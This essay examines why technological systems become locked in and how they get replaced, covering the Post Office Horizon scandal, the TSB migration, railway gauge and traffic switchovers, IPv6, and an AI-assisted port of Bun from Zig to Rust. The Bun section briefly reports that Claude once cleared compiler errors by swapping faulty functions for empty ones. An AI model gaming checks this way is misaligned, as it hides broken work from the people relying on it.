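Lanier extended his argument to law. A copyright law may forbid distributing a book without permission, but people interpret laws with some tolerance, so customers can still read a few pages in a bookshop. A program that enforces the same law has to allow or refuse each page.

*Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures* (Almada, 2023) examines laws that require designers to build legal rules into their software. Legal rules use general terms, so designers must decide what a rule means for their system and then choose a technical way to carry it out. For example, a draft of the European Union's AI Act required high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose. One designer might build the most accurate system possible, while another might accept slightly lower accuracy to make the system easier for people to understand.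 Both would comply, and each would have settled a question that the legislators left open.

A program applies its designer's interpretation of the law every time it runs, possibly for decades. Almada notes that businesses and public offices still use systems from the 1970s or earlier. In that time, courts may interpret the law differently, or social attitudes may change. A hate speech filter, for instance, depends on what a society regards as a joke or a legitimate protest. Meanwhile, the people who understood the program retire or die. If an organisation replaces the program, the designers of the new one often have to make it behave like the old one, so they copy the old interpretation too.

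Legislators also entrench rules on purpose, most obviously in constitutions, but later readers can interpret the same text differently. Suppose a law gives a higher benefit to anyone who "lives alone", and a designer encodes this as "no other adult has registered at the address". A court later rules that a person with a lodger still lives alone. A caseworker can apply the ruling the next morning without any change to the law's wording, but the program will keep rejecting people with lodgers until someone finds and rewrites the relevant line of code.

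The difference is one of degree, since lower courts may have to follow an old interpretation for years, while the owner of a small, well-kept program could correct it in an afternoon. Almada accepts that simple systems may cause little entrenchment and that stability can itself be a benefit. He proposes safeguards such as building software from parts that can be replaced separately. He argues from legal principles and examples in EU law, and does not measure how often outdated interpretations survive in working software.

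### What changes with machine learning

Engineers can search a conventional program's code for the places that expect a four-digit number, but a machine-learning model has no equivalent lines of code to find. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. A single behaviour usually depends on many weights, and each weight can affect many behaviours. To change one behaviour, developers can train a new model from the beginning or fine-tune the existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

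*The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues, 2025) compares a trained model to a baked cake. A baker who forgot the eggs can only decorate the cake or start again. The paper cites research suggesting that fine-tuning on human feedback mainly changes the style of a model's text and leaves its abilities largely unchanged, while retraining costs millions of dollars. It also reports that ChatGPT became worse at identifying prime numbers and writing simple code between spring and June 2023, presumably after updates meant to improve other abilities.

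These two findings are hard to reconcile, because an update should not have damaged a model's arithmetic if later training could only change its style. Together they suggest that developers can change a trained model but struggle to change only the behaviour they intend to. In another of the paper's examples, Google tried to make its Gemini image generator show a wider range of people, but the generator also produced pictures of racially diverse soldiers in Nazi Germany's army. All this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the cake is an analogy, so they don't establish how hard it is to change the models of 2026.

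Anyone who builds on a model also depends heavily on behaviour that nobody documented. Developers publish the interface for sending text to a model and receiving its answer, but they cannot list every answer it might give. A company may spend months wording its instructions to suit one version, and the same instructions may work less well with the next, even though the interface is identical. The company often cannot fix the model because, as Almada observes, most designers of AI systems rely on tools from a handful of providers and cannot alter them.

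A model's influence can also outlast the model. People publish text and images that AI systems produced, and developers sometimes deliberately add such material to their training data. A later model may then learn an earlier one's mistakes or turns of phrase, much as the designers of a new benefits program may copy the old program's interpretation of the law. Mundt and colleagues report that researchers disagree about when training on artificial data helps or harms a model, and that few people, if any, understand how the ingredients of a training set affect one another. An inherited mistake or phrase is therefore hard to trace to its source, whereas the benefits program's designers could at least look up the interpretation they were copying.

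### Code that nobody has read

AI systems can also write conventional software, and a developer may use it without reading the code. Whether this makes the software harder to change depends on which part of the work was already difficult.

Almada's argument suggests that code no person has read will be harder to change. Old systems are hard to change partly because the people who understood them have gone, and with unread code, no one understands it even when it is new. An AI system can describe what the code does, but the code may not show why a choice was made. For example, nothing in the school's register would show that its numbers have four digits because of the size of a plastic card. Without knowing the reason, an engineer cannot tell whether the limit still serves a purpose.

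The MIDI case gives some support to the opposite view, that AI could make such choices easier to change. Microsoft said it could not itself write the software needed to reconnect the old Hercules controllers, but would accept it from a volunteer. The obstacle was skilled labour, which hardly anyone would pay for to support a few ageing devices. If AI makes such work cheap, companies can afford to keep supporting older products that depend on their systems and that they would otherwise abandon. An AI system could also search all nine of the school's programs for the four-digit limit and rewrite each one, which would remove most of the known cost of the change.

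Making code easier to rewrite helps less when nobody knows what depends on it. Microsoft tested its MIDI release for years, yet several of the problems arose with particular drivers or devices made by other companies. Engineers can run an old program and its replacement on the same inputs and compare the results, and AI can help them try far more inputs. They will still miss a problem that appears only when a musician switches on his controller after starting his software, unless somebody thinks to test that. Neither Almada's argument nor the MIDI release compares AI-written code with code written by people, so they show where each difficulty lies but not which effect is larger.

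Relying on AI for maintenance also creates a new dependency. If only one company's model can understand a program, the program's owner needs that model to stay available and remain as capable. ChatGPT's decline in 2023 is weak evidence of how well current models write code, but it shows that an update can remove an ability users relied on.

A faithful rewrite of a program may also preserve rules that need changing. An AI system that reproduces the old benefits program exactly will reproduce its definition of living alone. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to keep, and an official who has never read the code may not know that this decision is needed.

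## How organisations, laws and habits come to protect a system

Organisations, laws and habits help keep a system in place, along with its programs and equipment. Companies borrow money to build it, people train to run it, officials write rules for it, and customers arrange their lives around it. All of them may lose something if the system is removed, including those who never chose it.

### Technological momentum

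The American historian Thomas Hughes called this build-up technological momentum. His 1969 article *Technological Momentum in History* follows the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers learned before the First World War to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at very high pressure. Germany needed ammonia for explosives during the war, so the company built huge plants and trained specialists to run them. When demand fell after the war, the specialists looked for other products to make with the same methods. They produced methanol, and later petrol from coal, which cost much more than petrol from oil wells. In December 1933 the company, by then part of the IG Farben group, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government in return for raising production.

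In a 1994 essay, *Technological Momentum*, Hughes placed the idea between two older views. Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change, while social constructivism holds that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Hughes thought that constructivism suits young systems, which people can shape fairly easily. He thought determinism suits a large, old system, which has so many employees, investors and customers that it influences them more than they influence it. He did not think momentum made change impossible.

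Momentum is a metaphor, and Hughes offered no unit for measuring it. A historian who infers a system's momentum from its survival cannot then use that momentum to explain the survival. Testing the idea requires identifying who would lose from a change and showing what they did to prevent it. In the BASF case, these were the managers and specialists of the high-pressure plants, and the 1933 agreement records what they obtained.

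### Carbon lock-in

Gregory Unruh applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels in his 1999 doctoral thesis and in the article *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000). He asked why industrial countries were slow to adopt energy-saving technologies that already seemed to pay for themselves. He argued that technologies and institutions had developed together into a "techno-institutional complex", in which each strengthens the other.

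A coal power company illustrates the links. A power station is expensive to build and lasts for decades. Once it is running, it is worth keeping as long as its income covers fuel, wages and repairs, whereas the price of power from a new wind farm must also cover construction. Universities train engineers for the power stations that exist, those engineers write the technical standards, and trade unions defend the jobs.

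Governments step in to make the electricity supply safe and bring it to everyone. Under one common form of regulation, officials let the electricity company charge enough to earn a set return on its approved investments, so it profits by building more. Households respond to cheap, reliable power by buying more appliances, which increases demand and justifies building another power station. Arthur's model of increasing returns includes only the people who adopt a technology, while Unruh adds officials, lenders and professionals, who may protect a technology without ever buying it.

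*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis, Caldeira and Matthews, 2010) estimates that the world's existing power stations, vehicles and factories would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2060 if they ran for their normal lifetimes and nobody replaced them with more equipment of the same kind. The calculation assumes that owners will not retire equipment early, so it measures the emissions at stake in this lock-in but not how strong the lock-in is.

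A simpler explanation for the slow change Unruh described is that the alternatives were more expensive or less convenient than their supporters believed. Solar panels and wind turbines have since become far cheaper and now make up most of the generating capacity added worldwide each year. Lower prices would help under either explanation, so this growth does not show which is correct. But governments helped bring prices down by subsidising early buyers, so institutions can also work against an established technology.

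### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by the Japanese company Fujitsu, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Faulty versions of Horizon showed shortfalls when no money was missing. According to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*, courts across the UK wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, and a public inquiry linked the scandal to 13 suicides.

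A change in the law made computer records harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was a burden in cases involving ordinary, reliable machines. After that, courts presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall therefore needed evidence of faults in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine.

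The prosecutions could also protect the system. Each conviction made Horizon's records look more trustworthy in the next case and gave the Post Office more to lose by admitting a fault, since one proven error could cast doubt on its earlier prosecutions. This could discourage awkward questions even if nobody planned it.

That protection eventually failed. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that these had caused shortfalls in branch accounts (The London Economic, *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*). In 2024 Parliament passed an act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once, but branches kept using later versions of Horizon.

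The technical reasons resemble those that make any heavily used program hard to change. In Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step*, the Post Office's technology chief, Paul Anastassi, says the Horizon platform has more than 80 components. Fujitsu manages only half of them, and the Post Office and other companies run the rest. The platform also connects to the Post Office's main finance system. Replacing the counter screens would leave most of this unchanged.

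Problems with funding and management also kept Horizon in use. A government spokesperson quoted by The London Economic blamed past under-investment. The Post Office tried to build its own replacement, called NBIT, but dropped the project as its cost and complexity grew. It then agreed to pay Fujitsu £47 million to extend the Horizon contract from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027.

Horizon is a clear case of lock-in as defined earlier, because the Post Office says it wants to leave both Fujitsu and Horizon as soon as possible. In the contests that Arthur modelled, users stay partly because they cannot all move together, whereas one organisation decides which system every Post Office branch uses. Leaving Horizon is difficult because of the work needed to replace it and years of decisions to put that work off.

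### Where the replacement stands

LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reports that the Post Office chose two companies, the consultancy Accenture and the retail software firm OneView Commerce. At the end of June 2026 the Post Office put off signing the contract for the new tills a third time, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026). On 24 August OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed the contract, for £141 million excluding VAT. It will supply an existing commercial product and introduce it in phases. Accenture is leading the takeover of Horizon's daily operation and the development of the software behind the tills.

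Before the Post Office signed that contract, Anastassi said that Fujitsu would be gone by summer 2027 and every trace of Horizon by 2030, probably sooner. The current extension ends in March 2027, so a summer departure would need a further arrangement with Fujitsu. Unnamed sources told the BBC that the deal could run into 2028. If Horizon lasts until 2030, it will have continued for about 11 years after the High Court ruled on its faults.

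The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts compensation for the scandal at about £1,731 million, paid to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. That is roughly 12 times the value of the OneView contract for new tills, although the contract covers only part of what must replace Horizon.

The comparison is still useful because different people bore the two costs. The Post Office would have had to pay for a new system in the early 2000s, while the subpostmasters were paying for the faults in the old one. Taxpayers have since funded the compensation. As of LBC's 2026 article *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*, Fujitsu had not yet paid any directly to the subpostmasters. An organisation that counts only its own switching cost will keep a harmful system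 longer than one that also has to pay for the harm.

Fujitsu's other government work shows a similar advantage for an existing supplier. After the scandal, the company voluntarily stopped bidding for new public contracts but made an exception for existing customers, who would find it hardest to leave Fujitsu. It has been seeking a £61 million contract, reportedly a renewal, for a system that processes tax returns.

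The Post Office is making two separate changes. Accenture will take over the running of the existing system, Horizon, from the current supplier. OneView's tills and the new software behind them will replace Horizon with another system of the same type, in which a computer works out what each branch owes.

The government is also compensating people harmed by Capture, a program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, and in October 2026 it confirmed an independent investigation into other early Post Office software. Better software should produce fewer false shortfalls, but it will not by itself change how managers and courts respond when someone disputes the computer's figure.

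### A forced change of supplier

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to leave a supplier much faster. It had been using Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic, on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

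On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep it out of defence work. But both men gave the defence department up to six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Allowing that long for a product the government had just called a security risk suggests that officials expected the switch to be difficult.

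That is a short time compared with the years the Post Office has needed. The military had used Claude for much less time than branches had used Horizon, and competitors already sold similar models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the order. The department would still have to test a new model, connect it to secure systems and rewrite instructions that staff had tailored to Claude.

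Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The department could therefore keep excluding Anthropic from its contracts, while other agencies were free to use Claude. Both rulings were provisional and left the main legal questions open.

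The order aimed to replace one language model with another. The department never proposed to do without language models, and the dispute began because it wanted to use one more freely. Switching models could still matter, because suppliers attach different conditions to similar products. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes but said that its agreement also contained limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. How much the department gained by switching would depend on how those limits work in practice.

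### Users who wanted to stay

Users' habits can protect a system too, though an owner may be able to override them. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users objected. Some had fitted their work around GPT-4o, and others liked its warmer manner or thought of it as a companion. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying users, and the company did so within a week.

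The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it removed the model on 13 February. By then, the company said, only 0.1 percent of users chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates how many would have kept using GPT-4o if OpenAI had changed nothing, because only paying users could choose it and they had to select it over a newer default.

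These users were not locked in to GPT-4o under the definition used here, because they preferred it to the alternative. Their attachment was strong enough that OpenAI reversed a decision within days, but they could not keep the model running for good, because OpenAI controlled the computers it ran on. Subpostmasters had the opposite problem with Horizon, which they could not refuse to use. In both cases the owner decided, and users had influence only to the extent that ignoring them would lose the owner money or damage its reputation.

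### Whether people forget the alternatives

Habits may also affect what people can want. Kuilman claims that people may stop being able to imagine life without a technology. This claim rests on technomoral change, the idea that a technology can alter the moral standards by which people judge it. As people grow used to a device, they revise what they consider normal or acceptable. Designers and lawmakers then work from the revised standards, so the next technology differs less from the last.

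People who often meet someone wearing smart glasses with cameras, for example, may come to expect less privacy in public, and may then object less to the next device that records them. Someone who judged the glasses only by these lower expectations would conclude that they had done little harm.

Kuilman thinks AI speeds up this process. He points out that ChatGPT changed office work within months, whereas roads and railways took decades to build. AI systems also learn from past records, so decisions based on their output may favour whatever already exists. Search engines and social media feeds influence which ideas people come across. These mechanisms are plausible, but again he does not measure them.

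One of his historical examples helps test the claim. Antibiotics, he writes, ended interest in treating infections with bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria. Hospitals now struggle with bacteria that resist antibiotics. But doctors in Soviet Georgia went on using bacteriophages, and researchers in other countries returned to them as resistance spread. The treatment remained available because a few people kept working on it during the decades when most of the medical world neglected it.

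Kuilman rejects technological determinism, although his argument could be read as implying it. If technology shapes people's values, and those values shape the next technology, it is unclear where anyone could choose a different course. Kuilman says that thoughts, other people and nature also influence values, and that politics influences technology. He also criticises people who present a social change as the unavoidable result of a machine, such as those who treat higher productivity as the automatic result of computers.

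His position is consistent if forgetting is only a tendency that people can resist. At times he goes further and fears that people may lose the ability to rebel against harmful technologies. That claim is very hard to test, because a survey cannot easily distinguish someone who has considered life without cars and rejected it from someone who has never been able to imagine it. The claim also leaves out the people whom a system harms, who have a strong reason to remember that things could be different. Subpostmasters, for example, kept disputing Horizon's figures for years while the Post Office insisted that the system was sound.

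The history of matches is evidence against the stronger claim. In the nineteenth century, many factories made matches with white phosphorus, which caused phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed workers' jawbones. Kuilman uses the disease as an example of people accepting suffering for economic gain, since the factory owners knew about the danger. But governments eventually ended the practice, decades after the matches had become an ordinary household product.

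Safer matches had been available for much of that time. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that used red phosphorus, which does not cause the disease. Its matches cost more than competitors' matches, and the factory closed after about ten years. In 1906 several European countries signed a convention in Bern to ban white phosphorus matches. Britain's ban took effect in 1910, and the United States began to tax the matches heavily in 1913. Once the law applied to every manufacturer, none could undercut the others by using the dangerous material.

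People had therefore not forgotten the alternative, and a society could abandon an established technology on moral grounds. But customers could go on striking matches as before, because manufacturers had found a safer compound that still let a match light on any rough surface. So the case does not show how readily people would give up a technology such as the car, where the alternative might require them to live closer to work or travel less.

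## Can a whole system be replaced at once?

The Post Office is replacing Horizon in phases. If people can hardly ever replace a whole system at once, it had no real alternative. Almada makes a milder claim, that some systems "might be too big to rebuild", and points to banking, healthcare and public administration. The stronger claim, that replacing a whole system in one go is virtually impossible, rests on four premises:

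1. Nobody knows everything the old system does, so nobody can fully specify a replacement.
2. Everything that depends on the old system must be ready for the new one at the same moment.
3. The service cannot stop while people make the change.
4. If the cutover fails, there is no way back.

Together, these premises describe a single attempt, made with incomplete knowledge, that has to succeed. But an organisation can sometimes make one of the premises false, which makes the cutover much less dangerous.

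### The odds that everything is ready

If 300 programs, devices or organisations depend on a system, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being ready on the day of the switch, the chance that all 300 are ready is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. On average, three will not be ready, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

The calculation assumes that one unready dependent ruins the cutover and that nobody has practised. Changing either assumption changes the result a great deal.

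| Arrangement | Chance that the cutover works |
|---|---|
| One attempt, and all 300 must be ready | 5% |
| One rehearsal first, after which people fix nine in ten of the faults | 74% |
| Two such rehearsals | 97% |
| No rehearsal, but the service can run with up to five dependents missing | 92% |

A rehearsal that removes nine faults in ten raises each dependent's chance of being ready from 99 to 99.9 percent. With 300 dependents, the chance that all of them are ready is then about 74 percent (0.999³⁰⁰). Even without a rehearsal, the replacement is more likely to succeed if it can tolerate a few failures, because only three are expected.

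A fallback is an older system, a manual procedure or trained staff that people keep ready in case they have to stop the new system. It doesn't improve the odds that the first attempt succeeds, but it limits the harm if that attempt fails. If people can return to the old system within an hour of a failed cutover, they can repair what broke and try again, and the odds of success rise from 5 to 74 to 97 percent over three attempts.

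In practice, faults are rarely independent. If all 300 dependents use the same component, they may all work or all fail together. If the component has a 99 percent chance of working, the cutover will probably succeed, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 300 fail, and being able to cope with five missing dependents would not help then.

### Three cutovers that worked

In 1886, railways in the southern United States changed the gauge of 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. Most lines in the region had rails 5 feet apart, while nearly all others in the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two gauges met, workers had to hoist each wagon and exchange its wheeled undercarriage. Gross (2019) explains in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* why no railway wanted to change alone. A railway at the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge to the other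 end of its own line, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

Most of the major railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed prices and shared out traffic. Its members decided in July 1885 to convert, and in February 1886 they committed to converting on 31 May and 1 June. Gross argues that the cartel gave them a place to coordinate and that its high prices let them recover the cost. He puts that cost at $1.2 million or more, about $31 million in 2019 dollars. One railway spent roughly 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks in gauge on conversion, so the change could have paid for itself in under two years.

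Two other lines had converted in 1881 and 1885, so the engineers had a procedure to copy. *The Night the Railroad Moved*, an article by railway enthusiasts, describes the preparations on the line from Atlanta to Chattanooga. Crews altered the wagons in advance and drove a row of spikes three inches inside the existing rail. On the day, more than 400 men only had to pull one rail loose, push it against the new spikes and fasten it. The railways also did not have to match the national standard exactly. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match an important northern neighbour, and trains could run across the half-inch difference from the standard.

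Some companies offered prizes to the crews that finished first. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3* (Chest of Books) reports that these crews tended to pull out too many spikes beforehand and put too few back, which made the track less safe. Crews had also driven some of the marker spikes slightly out of place. The conversion did not reach every line, but the share of southern track that met the national standard rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. Gross found that freight prices did not fall afterwards, so the cartel kept the savings.

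Sweden changed from driving on the left to driving on the right at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967. All its neighbours drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters rejected the change, but parliament approved it in 1963 and set up a commission to organise it. Over the next four years the commission ran a large publicity campaign, and bus companies rebuilt or replaced thousands of buses to put the doors on the other side. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs, mostly in a single day.

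The government banned most traffic during the night of the change, and for longer in the big cities. Drivers who were still on the road stopped at ten to five, moved to the other side of the road, and waited until five. Police recorded 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of them with injuries, but none of the deaths opponents had feared. Road accidents then fell for a while, probably because nervous people drove carefully, but returned to their earlier level within about two years. The project cost more than 600 million kronor, and Stockholm closed most of its tram lines because adapting them would have cost too much.

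The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, changed its protocol on 1 January 1983. A protocol is the set of rules by which computers exchange messages. The ARPANET replaced NCP, which worked only within a single network, with TCP/IP, which could join many networks together. A few hundred computers had to switch, and the US Department of Defense, which paid for the network, could cut off any that did not.

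In November 1981, the engineer Jon Postel published a plan for moving the network from NCP to TCP/IP. It gave sites a year in which they could run both protocols, with some machines relaying messages between the two. During 1982 the network's managers switched NCP off for a day, and later for two days, to show unprepared sites what would happen to them. Some sites were still not ready in January 1983 and needed several more months.

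In the three cases, a cartel, a parliament and the department that paid for the network could each set a date and enforce it. The organisers also stopped the service, or let parts of it stop. Southern trains stood still for a day and a half, Swedish drivers stayed at home for a night, and computers that were not ready lost their connection to the ARPANET while the rest carried on. The premise that a service cannot stop is therefore often too strong, since many services can stop briefly if people know in advance when it will happen.

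The cases are weaker evidence about the premise that nobody knows everything the old system does, because none of them replaced a whole system. The railways kept their stations, staff and engines, the Swedes kept their cars and roads, and the ARPANET kept its computers and cables. Each changed one shared rule that fit in a sentence or a published specification, so thousands of people could prepare separately and still know what the others would do.

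### A bank that moved over a weekend

The British bank TSB attempted a more complete replacement over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and still ran on Lloyds's systems, which its contract allowed it to use until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's platform, Proteo. Sabadell had moved other banks to Proteo in Spain, but the British version was new. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), no major UK bank had attempted a migration of this scale and complexity before.

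The customers' data moved successfully, but the new platform began to fail almost at once. People who could not log in telephoned the bank and overloaded its lines. Others queued in branches, where the computers were also slow. Each way of reaching the bank normally served as a fallback for the others, so a failure in one put more strain on the rest.

The failures affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, according to the Bank of England. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints over the following year and £32.7 million in compensation. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018. The two regulators fined it £48.65 million, bringing fines and compensation to about £81 million, excluding what TSB itself spent on repairs.

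Both regulators traced the technical faults to configuration, capacity and coding. One configuration fault involved the two data centres, which were designed to share the work so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them running together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to test only one. Staff regarded this as a technical matter and did not take it to the committee responsible. After the cutover, errors in how the two centres worked together locked customers out of online and mobile banking. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks testing the centres together would probably have revealed the problem.

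SABIS in turn relied on 85 other companies. If each had a 99 percent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all were ready would be about 43 percent. TSB sought reassurance and received a letter from SABIS that referred to confirmations from its most important suppliers. The regulators found that these confirmations were partly statements of hope, and all but one listed unfinished tasks or tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, over the assurance he gave the board about SABIS. The fine was £116,600 before a 30 percent discount, according to the Bank of England.

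TSB also could not return to the Lloyds system once the data had moved. Its emergency instructions covered only the first 48 hours. The bank told the regulator that it would not have gone ahead if it had thought an incident of this size might happen. But because it could not go back, TSB had more reason than most banks to plan for such an incident, even if it considered one unlikely.

The TSB case confirms that a cutover without a fallback can do great harm. It is weaker evidence that the cutover could not have worked. TSB chose a date first and fitted the work to it, and it finished testing only the day before its board met to approve the move. It had six years left on its contract with Lloyds, so it could have rehearsed more. Defenders of the stronger claim could answer that large organisations usually work under such pressure, so well-prepared cutovers will be rare even if they are feasible.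 Testing that answer would require counting many migrations, including uneventful ones that go unreported.

### A change that nobody can order

The protocol that the ARPANET adopted in 1983 included version 4 of the Internet Protocol, or IPv4, which gives each connected device a numerical address. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people alive today. Engineers published a successor, IPv6, in 1995, with enough addresses for any foreseeable purpose. The central stock of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Yet three decades after IPv6 was published, Google's measurements suggest that only about half of Google's users connect over it.

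A device with only an IPv6 address cannot exchange data directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Networks therefore run both versions or translate between them. An operator that adds IPv6 must keep supporting IPv4 for everyone who has not switched, so it pays for two systems and saves little until nearly everyone else has switched too. Meanwhile, engineers have eased the shortage of IPv4 addresses by finding ways for many devices to share one.

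The move to IPv6 has gone fastest where operators had little existing equipment to support. The Indian company Jio, for example, opened a mobile network in 2016 that used IPv6 from the start, and most Indian users now connect that way.

In 1983 one department could disconnect a few hundred computers. Nobody can disconnect the tens of thousands of separate networks and billions of devices that make up the internet today, and a shutdown of even a few hours would do far more harm. The case against a single cutover is most convincing under these conditions. The internet has kept working throughout the change, which suggests that a slow replacement can be a reasonable choice as well as a sign of being stuck.

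### Replacing a system piece by piece

Programmers often replace a large system function by function while it stays in use. They sometimes call this the strangler fig pattern, after a plant that grows around a tree and eventually replaces it. A bank might first put a small program in front of its old system to receive every request and pass it on. Engineers then build a new component for one task, such as changing a customer's address, and send only those requests to it. They can send the requests back to the old system if the component fails, and they move the next task once it works. They switch off the old system only after they have moved every task.

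Gradual replacement does not make problems any less likely. Suppose the 300 dependents move in 30 groups of ten. If each group has about a 90 percent chance of moving without trouble, the chance that all 30 do so is still about 5 percent, and on average about three groups will have a problem. But each problem affects ten dependents instead of 300, and the engineers can return that group to the old system while they look for the cause. Gradual replacement also helps when nobody knows everything the old system does, because the unknown dependencies emerge a few at a time.

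An organisation that replaces a system gradually has to run the old and new systems together for years and keep staff who understand both. If both systems hold a customer's address, a change in one must be copied to the other. The project may also run out of money after the easy parts have moved, leaving the organisation to maintain both systems permanently.

TSB moved a few functions to its new platform before the main migration, and some of those failed or recovered slowly. The bank treated these problems as expected dips in service. The early functions were also simpler than the remaining ones and involved fewer suppliers, so even if they had moved smoothly, that would have been limited evidence about how the rest would go. Migrating in small steps gives early warning of problems, but this helps only if someone is willing to delay the next step in response.

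A deeper objection is that small steps can preserve a bad overall design. Each new part must work with the old parts that remain, so it inherits their assumptions. Take the school whose pupil numbers have only four digits. If it replaces its programs one at a time, each new program has to accept four-digit numbers as long as any old one does. The school could end up with nine modern programs that still use four-digit numbers. No single step would have been a mistake, and changing the numbers would never have been the easiest next step.

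The school can avoid this by having every new program accept both the old numbers and longer ones, long before anyone issues a longer one. Once the last old program is gone, the school can change the numbers in an afternoon. This works because a program can handle both formats at once, but some changes have no such halfway stage. Sweden, for example, could not have moved lorries to the right side of the road in spring and cars in autumn. Where an intermediate stage would be worse than both the old system and the new one, a cutover may be the only way to change the design, and the best planners can do is prepare for it gradually.

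### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

AI may make it much cheaper to write the replacement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI to port Bun, a program he created, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript software, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success.

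Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, the new language, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimates that rewriting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He says the team would never have done that. The AI rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

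Sumner considered a gradual port but rejected it because it would have needed temporary code to connect the two languages. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, and two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. After reorganising the new code, they had about 16,000 compiler errors to clear. At one stage Claude dealt with such errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner rewrote its instructions.

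The port depended above all on Bun's tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. Because they are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, Sumner could run the same tests on the new program. He merged the new code on 14 May 2026, after it had passed all of them on every supported platform. Without the tests, he would have had no practical way to find out whether more than a million lines of new code worked.

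Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. In another, a line of code that checked a result also did necessary work. The Zig version always ran that line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the work was no longer done. The team relied on tests in place of full knowledge of the old program, but the tests missed both faults.

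Sumner also kept the old design on purpose. He asked for a close translation, which the team could compare with the original, and plans to improve the structure in small steps later. Replacing every line at once therefore left the old design in place, though the team could now change it in a language they preferred.

The port does not show how to get every dependent ready at once, because that problem hardly arose. Software that ran on the old Bun could run on the new one unchanged, except where the new version had faults. The developers replaced their code all at once, but users did not have to switch on the same day. Volunteers tried a preview version first, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adopted the new Bun in June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed that Claude Code was using it when he found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy. In mid-July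 Bun had still not published the Rust version as an ordinary release.

The port also did not test whether a service can stop or whether people can go back after a failure. The old Bun kept working throughout, and anyone who had trouble with the new one could reinstall the last Zig version. Software that people install separately has this advantage with or without AI. A bank cannot so easily let each customer choose between two versions of its accounts, because every payment changes the records that both versions need.

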